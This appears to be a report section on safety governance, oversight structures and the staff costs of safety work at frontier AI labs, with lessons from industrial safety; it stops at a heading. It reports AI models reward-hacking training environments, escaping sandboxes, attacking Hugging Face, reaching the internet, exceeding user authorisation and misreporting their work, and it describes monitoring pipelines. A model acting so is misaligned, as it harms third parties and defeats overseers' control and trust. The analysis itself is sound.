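Anthropic gives more formal power to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), examined the version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the end of 2025. Under that version, staff tested a model and sent reports on its capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties included approving training and release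 decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took on the role in October 2024.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal authority than a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the officer approves decisions and the group only gives advice. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the policy whether the officer counted as a decision-maker or as someone meant to challenge the decision-makers. This is a problem because Kaplan was also chief science officer. A chief science officer who helps to plan a model has reason to want it released, and as Responsible Scaling Officer he also has to judge whether it is safe. NASA's chief engineer had a similar difficulty with waivers he had approved himself. Anthropic also had no standing committee to challenge Kaplan. The policy provided for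 internal and external feedback, but left much of it to discretion.

More people could see the decision at Anthropic, where the chief executive and the officer shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release, along with the safeguards report and the feedback they had received. The trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The policy didn't give them a veto over a release, even if they could see that the decision was reckless. Their main power is to appoint different directors, which takes months or years to have an effect and is of little use against an imminent release.

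Anthropic staff could report a breach of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report was about the officer. Anthropic also promised not to impose agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's framework also lets any employee raise concerns, but Stelling and colleagues gave it a much lower score on this point because it doesn't promise protection from retaliation.

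Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and a published safety roadmap. The officer and the trust are long-standing parts of the company, but the exact sequence of reports and approvals described here comes from the older version.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind has relied on internal councils. In 2025 it described a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president of responsibility, Helen King, which checks projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a separate AGI Safety Council that focused on extreme risks from future systems. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, a group outside the model team runs the final safety tests, keeps the questions secret from the developers and passes back only general findings, so the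 developers can't train the model to pass.

Little of this appears in Google DeepMind's framework. A version from February 2025 named the councils as bodies that might approve the response to a dangerous capability. The version Stelling and colleagues assessed mentions only "appropriate corporate governance bodies". It doesn't identify who makes the final decision, who could reverse it or what the directors see. The councils may work as before, but outsiders can no longer use the framework to hold a named body accountable.

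Microsoft makes designated senior executives responsible for risk, and its framework comes under the company's ordinary corporate governance, including internal audit. This arrangement resembles the doctrine of line ownership in older industries. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though the officer's role is unclear in the framework.

Meta's framework describes how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, a process that includes a particular leadership team. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk. The framework gives little detail on who could challenge the leadership team if it judged the risk to be lower than the testers did.

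xAI's framework is the vaguest on decisions. It says the company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are serious and unjustifiable, and it doesn't set up any regular reports on risk to senior managers or the board. It is stronger on protection for employees who report breaches, including to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Such protection is valuable, but it relies on an employee to raise the alarm after the ordinary process has failed.

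### How the frameworks scored on governance

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for governance was 20 per cent, and scores ranged from 7 per cent for Cohere to 49 per cent for Anthropic. The table gives the results for the six developers discussed here, with scores for individual criteria in brackets.

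| Developer | Governance score | Scored well on | Scored badly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | An executive risk officer (75%); an oversight body outside the board (75%) | An advisory committee (10%) |
| OpenAI | 35% | An advisory committee (90%); a board committee (90%) | Internal audit (0%) |
| Microsoft | 25% | A public account of its governance (90%); named owners of risk (75%) | External audit (10%) |
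| xAI | 16% | Protection for employees who speak up (75%) | Rules for release decisions (10%); reports to senior managers (0%) |
| Meta | 15% | Rules for release decisions (75%) | Internal audit (0%) |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | Tracking risks (50%) | A public account of its governance (10%) |

None of the twelve companies had a central risk function that coordinated all its work on AI risk. NVIDIA came closest, scoring 50 per cent, because its framework mentions risk management teams with the authority to intervene. Only G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had a proper management committee for AI risk.

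A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, compared with only 39 per cent for doing the same on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may not yet know how to measure some risks from AI, but could already adopt the risk committees, risk officers and auditors that banks and nuclear plants use. The governance gap may therefore be a matter of choice. This is plausible, though they also mention another explanation for the high peer score, which is that companies that don't train the most advanced models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out what they have written.

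The scores measure what companies have written down. A developer with excellent internal checks but a vague document would score badly, and Google DeepMind may be an example. Conversely, OpenAI's advisory committee earned 90 per cent even though leadership appoints its members and can ignore its advice. The scorers partly accounted for this elsewhere by giving OpenAI only 50 per cent for its ability to challenge management. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they used a model of good risk management that SaferAI had helped to develop. Someone who thinks a small AI company shouldn't be organised like a bank would choose different criteria.

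METR found some form of accountability in all twelve frameworks. This is compatible with the median of 20 per cent because METR recorded whether a company had stated any intention to set up oversight, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much it had committed to. Many companies had committed to very little, using phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions.

### What outside rules require

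The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most specific requirements. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on responsibility, and Meta refused to sign at all. The code asks signatories to divide responsibility for severe risks into four parts:

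- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that those activities create.
- At least one other executive, who doesn't run those activities, supports the owners and monitors what they do.
- Internal or external auditors assure the board that the system works.

A company can meet the requirement in other ways, but the code presumes that it has complied if it follows this pattern. Under the third part, a vice president of research and safety at OpenAI could own the risks but couldn't also be the executive who monitors the risk owners. OpenAI would need to give that job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer.

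In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. The framework makes an American company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible for complying with Californian law and an Irish subsidiary responsible for complying with the EU code. The Irish company's directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes. They have a legal duty, but the researchers who build the models and the executives who release them mostly don't work for the Irish company. How much the directors can do therefore depends on what the parent company tells them and whether it listens to them.

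The second framework also gives the legal department a large role in safety governance. The heads of safety systems and preparedness, the Safety Advisory Group and several other executives can propose changes to the framework, and the lawyers run the process and determine which changes the rules require. Important changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish directors, and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days. Lawyers now take part in decisions that safety staff used to discuss among themselves, and someone has to keep the two frameworks consistent.

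California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prescribes much less structure and doesn't require a safety committee or a particular reporting line. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure the company carries out its own rules. The law also requires a channel through which employees can report serious dangers anonymously, and regular updates on those reports for the company's officers and directors.

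Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the law leaves it unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. A developer that promises its advisory group will review every model violates its framework if the group misses one, but it can avoid that risk by writing that the group "may" review models. California could end up with frameworks that companies follow because they require so little.

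The most recent commitments came from the White House. According to the Associated Press, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court, but it could still change some companies' structures, because only OpenAI's framework described a dedicated board committee for these risks when Stelling and colleagues scored the six companies. Anthropic's board received the reports but had no such committee. The other four would have to create one or show that an existing committee already does the job.

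## What extra work do AI safety teams take on, and what does it cost?

Approving a new model is only one step in releasing it. Before that decision, people have to test the model, build its safeguards, brief outside testers and write the system card. Afterwards, they have to monitor its behaviour and deal with any problems.

Much of this work falls to safety staff. Some of it is safety judgement, such as deciding how dangerous a model is or whether a safeguard works. The rest is coordination, such as getting results, fixes and signatures from other teams in time for the launch. Developers describe these tasks publicly but don't publish how their staff divide their time, so the split in this table is an inference from what each task involves.

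| Task | Safety judgement | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Does the result show a dangerous ability? | Getting the right version of the model, computing time and repairs from other teams |
| Safeguards | Would this filter stop a determined user? | Agreeing with product teams what it may block and when it will be ready |
| Outside testers | Which of their findings matter? | Contracts, accounts, secure access and answers to questions |
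| System card | How serious is a risk that nobody fully understands? | Collecting results from every team and settling the wording |
| Launch review | Are the safeguards good enough? | Assembling the reports and getting them to the reviewers on time |
| Regulators | Is this event serious enough to report? | Deadlines, filings and meetings with lawyers |
| Monitoring after release | Is this alert real? | Rotas, and reaching the team that can stop the model |
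| Incident response | What went wrong, and is it safe to restart? | Warning the people affected and getting each team to make its repairs |

Coordinating outside testers isn't necessarily an expansion of a safety team's remit, since the developer may have hired someone specifically to do it. Outsiders who haven't seen a team's remit can't tell which tasks the company assigned and which the team gradually took on.

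### From the first tests to the system card

Safety staff start work on a model while it is still in training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives the model tasks in simulated environments and rewards it for succeeding. If an environment is faulty, the model may earn the reward by cheating and then cheat elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company looks for such faults in its training environments. Automated reviewers flag suspicious environments, and a person judges each flag. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. It asked the teams that owned the environments to test and repair them, and it required every repaired environment to be recertified before anyone trained on it again. During the freeze it flagged more than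 10 per cent of the environments in use.

It takes judgement to decide whether an environment rewards cheating and coordination to get its owner to repair it, and in practice each depends on the other. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and expects its staff to work more closely with the environments' owners, who know what each task is supposed to do.

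Job descriptions give only a partial picture of the work on safeguards. According to Anthropic's alignment science blog, the company's Safeguards organisation builds the infrastructure for deployment, puts safety mechanisms in place and maintains user policies. A 2025 hiring post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, asked for people with a strong background in machine learning and required no specific safety experience. Someone who took the job would presumably expect to build filters. But a filter that blocks malware may also block a legitimate security researcher, so its builder will probably spend some of the week negotiating with the people who sell the product, which recruiters seldom mention.

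Coordinating outside testers takes a lot of work. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI used more than 100 of them before it launched GPT-4o in 2024. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and tested successive versions of the model over several months. Somebody had to recruit them, give them access to each version and sort their reports, though the description doesn't cover who did this or how long it took.

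This coordination can prevent harm directly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had mistakenly left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. The company now asks outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. It also asks them to check that each task can be solved, since a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way round it, and to state in every prompt what the model may access. Making sure that testers follow these rules is safety work, like stopping one crew from working above another at the solvents plant, and unlike allocating the crane.

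David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years at OpenAI, an average of one every three and a half months. He resigned and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his phrase "perpetual sprints", and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports his view that sprinting from launch to launch leaves too little room for care.

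Robinson is one person, and people who resign in public usually have strong feelings about their old employer. He was complaining about haste and overconfidence, not paperwork. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of protection that catch individual mistakes. The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant had many specialists and procedures, so his remedy would probably add coordination. It might still be the right remedy if the company also gave people time for that work.

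### Regulators, alerts and incidents

Regulators also set deadlines. When California's SB 53 was still a bill, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that it would require large developers to share internal assessments confidentially and report security incidents within 15 days, among other duties. In Europe, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

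A technical expert has to judge whether an incident is serious or a report is out of date. She may also end up formatting the filing and tracking the deadline, which don't require her expertise, because the lawyers keep asking her questions. The solvents plant's safety department came to fill in customer questionnaires in the same way.

Once people are using a model, any failure can send staff back to earlier tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for a long time. Employees who tried it found failures that the company's tests hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

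The workload also depends on the number of incidents. The News International reported that OpenAI had warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents by October, and Asianet Newsable reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. At ten minutes each, 30,000 incidents would take one specialist 5,000 hours, or about three working years. The real figure could be lower because AI systems probably do much of the first sorting, but a few serious cases could take longer than all the minor ones together.

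### Risk reports and resident evaluators

The roadmap and regular risk reports in Anthropic's rewritten policy also take staff time. The August risk report explains how the company monitors its own coding agents. Risk reports are due even when there is no launch, so staff who also contribute to the system cards that accompany launches have fewer quiet weeks to catch up.

Risk reports can be worth the effort. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that they often reveal things that embarrass the companies and alarm everyone else. He also doubts that a law requiring such reports could stop an unwilling company from gaming them. A company that wrote one only to satisfy the law would be doing demonstrated safety work, and its specialists would spend as many hours on it as specialists at a company that used the report to find its weaknesses.

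Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders permanent access like an employee's. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the team would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

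In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may, among other things, receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and technical documents, and talk to the staff responsible.

Apollo is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months of work. Its terms, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also create work for OpenAI. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

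If an engineer told Apollo that one batch of training data rewarded deception, someone at OpenAI would have to find the batch, decide whether the engineer was right, ask whether the details are secret and approve the wording. Only checking the engineer's claim is safety judgement, and the other steps are coordination. Neither company has published how long that coordination takes.

thezvi argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has provided access that is fully like an employee's, because protecting trade secrets makes it "expensive and annoying". Restricting access may simply move the cost, however. An evaluator with an employee's account can look up a training record herself. Without one, she has to ask somebody to find the record, check it for secrets and send it to her.

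The companies also benefit. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, help find faults, and write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Some of the hours spent helping Goodfire may save those researchers time later.

### Alerts at three in the morning

OpenAI used to concentrate its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, it extended the monitoring to many more training runs, tests and internal uses of its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the steps:

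- Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word.
- If they find something suspicious, AI investigators examine the model's reasoning and its use of tools.
- If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
- If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

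This lets safety staff stop work, at least for a while, but it also puts them on call. When the company monitors everything, even a low rate of false alarms can take up a lot of staff time. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts people receive, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the system checks 200,000 agent sessions a day and wrongly pages people in one session out of 10,000. That makes 20 false alarms a day. If one person from each of the three teams spends half an hour on each alarm, the company uses 30 hours of staff time a day (20 × 3 × 0.5).

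Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports evidence that the monitoring works. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the system with that attack in mind.

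A better test came in September, when a model in training used a fault in the network's address system to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. That speed is only useful if someone who understands the alert is available to give the order.

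### Safety cases for training runs

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a large training run is safe enough to start. It wants these to develop into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case normally argues that a system is safe to deploy. OpenAI would make the argument before training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not employees' or customers' use of the finished model.

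*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, outlines guidelines that would require work from safety staff and others. People and AI agents would check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. Staff would attack the isolated environment to find ways out, store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and keep someone on call for urgent alerts. The guidelines would also require approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, written dissents, and an investigation after any serious failure.

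An adviser supported the Nimrod safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports, and AI safety reviews could go wrong in the same way. OpenAI's request for dissents might help, because someone who has to explain in advance how a run could fail has a reason to read the evidence. But if people write dissents only to fill in the form, the company will have added another document without giving anyone more reason to read the evidence.

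OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, but it had still introduced them by November. It acknowledged that these and its other new requirements slow model releases. Aviation engineers can often rely on decades of tests on similar parts, but an AI developer may find new behaviour in every model, so its safety staff can't reuse much of the argument from the last safety case.

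### Earlier studies of ethics staff

Nobody seems to have observed a frontier safety team for months, as Huising did with the health physicists at Eastern. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who worked on ethics at technology companies.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd studied the people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley companies, whom they called "ethics owners". In corporate language, a project's owner makes sure it gets done across the company but does not necessarily control the departments that do the work. An ethics owner therefore had a coordination role from the start.

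Metcalf and his co-authors found that ethics owners had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that talented people can sort out ethical problems for themselves, that problems have technical solutions, and that ethics has to be compatible with the market. An ethics owner who wanted a product team to drop a profitable feature would have trouble justifying this in terms her colleagues accepted, and would find it easier to persuade them to adopt a checklist.

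Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), they describe a gap between what companies promised and what they did, and three obstacles the workers faced. Product launches took priority over ethics. Companies rewarded progress they could measure, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on to learn what was happening.

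The workers depended heavily on goodwill, since they often had to persuade a product team to make changes it could refuse. After a reorganisation they might have to start again with strangers. Workers who raised a problem also took a personal risk, because colleagues could see them as an obstacle to the launch. Ali and her co-authors found that people from marginalised backgrounds were especially exposed to this risk.

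Some of this probably applies to frontier safety teams. Robinson's account of launches is similar, and OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2024. A specialist who has just learned which engineer can fix a broken filter can no longer use that knowledge if either of them moves.

But a frontier safety team can usually rely on more than goodwill. It has a published framework, some legal backing and tests that produce numbers, although these don't establish how a model will behave after release. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April, the environment owners' participation didn't depend on liking the safety staff. Frontier safety researchers may also have higher status, because many have the same technical skills as the people whose models they test.

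Neither study measured how many hours people spent on coordination. People who agree to an interview about ethics may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies are good evidence that coordination without authority can be slow and personally risky, but poor evidence about how common this is at a company such as Anthropic in 2026.

### What headcounts leave out

No frontier developer appears to have published how many hours its safety staff spend on coordination or how much delay that coordination causes. Most of the figures these developers do publish concern the cost of safety decisions or incidents.

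The cost of an expanded safety function is what the company would save if safety staff handed their extra tasks to someone better placed, or if everybody stopped doing them. This excludes costs the company would bear even if its safety staff kept to their remit. For example, a developer loses income if it shelves a model because the model deceives people, and it has to investigate and repair the damage if its agents break into somebody else's computers.

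The number of safety staff doesn't measure this cost either. In a March column for Bloomberg Opinion, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The estimate supports her argument that companies spend far more on making models powerful than on making them safe, but it can't show how safety staff divide their time between, for example, tests and meetings.

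The number of safety staff also depends on who is counted. Suppose a company has 100 permanent safety staff and moves another 150 people to security for three months. It could report 100 safety staff, 250 at the peak, or an average of 137.5 over the year. Readers couldn't tell from any of these figures whether the permanent staff's remit had grown.

### Anthropic's reassignments and delay

By its own account, Anthropic similarly redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in April 2026, moved some researchers to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. It set strict conditions for each team to meet before returning to its old work, and most teams had met them by early summer.

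Anthropic hasn't published how long each engineer was away. If the average was ten weeks, the project took 1,500 engineer-weeks, or about 33 working years. That is a lot of time, but engineers from the main business spent it on security work, so it isn't an example of an expanded safety function, in which safety staff take over line managers' tasks. The engineers cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems and blocked outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. This work was much closer to installing safeguards than to doing paperwork.

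The project also began before Anthropic disclosed its July incidents, so it was mainly the result of a decision to improve security. An even clearer example is a smaller decision in February, when Anthropic chose to throw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and retrain it. The model had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward for honesty.

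In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

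Anthropic's six-week training delay may be a bigger sacrifice than it sounds. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at some tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring as much progress as 12 weeks did then. The company won't lose all of that progress, because its researchers can do other work while they wait. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, although they may have been reacting to something else.

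Some of the six weeks could still be coordination. If Anthropic needs four weeks to secure a computing cluster and another two to get everyone to agree that it is secure, those two weeks should be counted separately, but the company gave only the total.

### OpenAI's pauses and shelved model

OpenAI's figures combine the effects of incidents and safety decisions. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, in response to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It also stopped many other jobs, then reviewed each one to decide whether it was safe to restart. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't say how much they cost.

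OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the model activity being monitored. This covers running the monitors, but not the people who answer the alerts. Monitoring makes up a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing bill, because the company also uses computers for work that the monitors don't check. Altman said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in remarks that thezvi reproduces.

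After a model reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The company later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek trade press. That is plausible, but OpenAI had a reason to emphasise the disadvantage, because it was also using the pause to argue for common standards that would bind its competitors.

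GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved later that month, was a separate case. According to Saachi Jain, in a Wall Street Journal account quoted by thezvi, the model exceeded what users had authorised and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. thezvi also quotes the company's hope of using the same underlying model for later versions, so OpenAI lost a release but probably not everything it had spent on the model. If the tests were right, the company would have had to hold the model back however efficiently its safety staff worked.

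If coordination delayed research, it most likely did so when paused jobs were being restarted after the Hugging Face attack. A job might have waited a week for engineers to build a safer environment or for someone to read the restart request. Researchers would have lost the same time either way, but more reviewers or fewer approvals could have prevented only the second delay.

OpenAI could probably separate the two. It knows that someone opened September's alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it. It could just as easily record how long a finished test report or a request to restart a job goes unread.

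## How can an organisation keep the coordination and limit the cost?

A company that knows how its safety staff spend their hours can stop some of the work or give it to somebody better placed to do it. Either change can do harm, because the work may have been preventing an accident or teaching the person who did it something nobody else at the company knew. If the company can tell which work is useless, stopping it takes fewer staff hours than reassigning it.

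### Contribution, confidence and consensus

In his 2020 talk, Provan proposed asking three questions about every form, meeting, course and audit:

- Contribution: which risk is it meant to reduce, and how?
- Confidence: what evidence is there that it does this in practice?
- Consensus: do workers, managers, technical experts and safety staff agree that it is needed?

The organisation then repairs or removes whatever fails. This saves time mostly for the people who fill in the forms, but also for the safety staff who follow up with them.

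Managers at one mine told Provan that people completed hundreds of Take 5 hazard check cards a day, which they took as evidence that the check was working. He and the managers read all the cards from one month, about 8,000. Two recorded a hazard, and both were from the same worker, who had reported a broken machine on consecutive days. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job had to be done, so he did it and went back to just ticking the boxes.

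Provan also asked a safety team of about 150 people to rate roughly 25 of their organisation's safety activities by how much each reduced risk. The team rated more than half of the activities neutral.

A review can also show that a practice that looks useless is worth keeping. Managers at a mine in Papua New Guinea wanted to scrap a similar card because it was in English, which the workers didn't speak. Provan found that the supervisor sat down with 10 or 12 workers, laid out a card for each and asked what to write on it. Each worker had to make a point that nobody else had made. Provan called it the best conversation of its kind he had seen in 20 years. He also credits it with the site's years without injuries, which is harder to establish. But the managers had clearly misjudged the card, because they hadn't looked at how people used it.

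An activity that fails the review may only need fixing. Raheemy and colleagues suggest asking which parts of it add value and which only add work, because organisations otherwise tend to keep everything in the name of safety or cut too much in the name of reducing bureaucracy. Queensland Urban Utilities, for example, dropped its written pre-start form but kept the pre-start conversation and trained people to hold it.

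Consensus is a risky test of whether to keep a safety check if a company applies it too literally. Provan says that if everyone doesn't agree, then no one does, so one group's dislike of a check would be enough to count against it. A crane driver may find a radio check tedious, while the people under the load are glad of it. When groups disagree like this, the company has good reason to look at the check more closely before deciding whether to remove it.

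Shire warns in the myosh article that even deliberate attempts to simplify safety tend to produce rules that are too general. For example, a plant that merges six short permits into one long one has fewer documents, but people whose work doesn't involve radiation have to read the questions about it.

A single company can remove only some of its safety documents, because clients, certifiers and regulators ask for many of them. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard argues for agreement across the whole industry. RMIT University's *Completion of first SHINe project* describes a more modest start, in which organisations map a process they share, such as bringing a new subcontractor onto a site, and look for changes they can all accept.

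### What happened when companies removed things

In the best-known trial, Downer, an Australian contractor that works on water projects, let some of its construction partners work under their own safety systems instead of several overlapping ones. According to the Australian Water Association's *'It's not the paper that keeps us safe'* (2020), this saved about 14 per cent of the project's cost in the 2017–18 trial, and the savings later settled at 9 per cent. Downer reported no decline in safety behaviour or outcomes.

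A second stage, which began in 2019, examined five controls separately. Australian Water Association's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* reports that the hazard cards were a waste of time and that the company should abandon them. Inductions and pre-start meetings only needed their generic content removed. Permits were often cluttered but still useful. These findings are more useful than a general instruction to cut paperwork because they differ by control.

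Provan says that trials with control groups found other benefits besides savings. Workers took more safety precautions on their own initiative and followed the remaining rules better, perhaps because they believed that any rule that had been kept must matter.

There are reasons to be cautious about Downer's figures, which the company produced itself and the trade press reported. Griffith University's safety laboratory verified the result, but its researchers also introduced the idea of safety clutter, and Provan runs a safety consultancy. According to RMIT University's *Safeguard conference*, researchers are trying out a decluttering tool on real construction projects, which may provide more evidence.

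### Controls that look useless in most years

The trials are least informative about rare disasters. Suppose a plant has an alarm for an event that happens about once in 50 years. A manager who reviews the last three years has about a 94 per cent chance (0.98³) of finding that the alarm was never needed.

A removal trial has the same problem. If ten sites drop a control for a year and none has a serious accident, each site's annual chance of one could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). To rule out a chance above 1 per cent, the company would need a total of about 300 years of operation across all its sites without a serious accident. Downer's trial was far too small to rule that out.

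Asking workers doesn't settle which safety checks are necessary. They know exactly how long a check takes, but even someone with 20 years' experience may never have seen the event it guards against. Their opinion is good evidence that a form is confusing or that nobody reads it, but weak evidence that a gas detector is unnecessary.

A company does better to ask whether the hazard still exists, whether another control covers it, and whether the existing control would work if needed. It can often test the last of these without waiting for an accident. Provan says it has been known for 20 years that drivers' forklift inspections miss bald tyres. A manager could fit a worn tyre to a parked forklift, have someone stand by to stop anyone driving it away, and see who reports it. If ten drivers in a row sign the forklift off, the inspection doesn't work. Because the hazard still exists, the company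 needs to replace the inspection with a better one rather than just drop it.

The evidence required to remove a safety control should depend on what the control does. An organisation can drop a third signature on a permit if the signatory never reads the permit, but a device that stops a tank from overfilling should stay until an engineer has shown what else would prevent overfilling.

### Owners and expiry dates

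Reviews take time, and in a busy year people postpone them. One remedy is to give each new requirement an owner, who can change or withdraw it, and a date on which it lapses unless the owner renews it. This helps stop rules that everyone has to follow from slowly piling up. Provan would ask his three questions about new requirements too, including those that come from audits and accident investigations. If the company writes down the answers, the owner can check them when the date arrives.

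Who decides whether to renew a rule probably matters more than whether it has an expiry date. At the solvents plant, exempting cold-water pipes from the flange rule took four people's agreement. If the rule had an expiry date but any of the four could insist on renewing it, and each independently had a 30 per cent chance of doing so, it would survive about three times in four (1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76), the same as without a date. If the maintenance manager decided alone after hearing the others, and was as likely as any of them to want the rule, it would survive only 30 per cent of the time.

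Renewals also create work. A plant with 300 requirements that each last three years has to review 100 a year, which takes 50 working days at half a day each. An owner who doesn't have that time will renew the whole list without reviewing it properly. Legislators have more experience with expiry dates, and they often renew too. The US Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act and made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

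Letting a useful protection lapse is more dangerous than keeping one that is no longer needed, and it can happen when a control's owner leaves and nobody notices the expiry date. For controls on major hazards, the date should therefore trigger a review while the control stays in force.

Nobody appears to have tested expiry dates on safety rules, so the case for them is indirect. Raheemy and colleagues found requirements that had once met a real need but that nobody had revisited. An expiry date would at least have made someone review them.

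### Returning the risk to line managers

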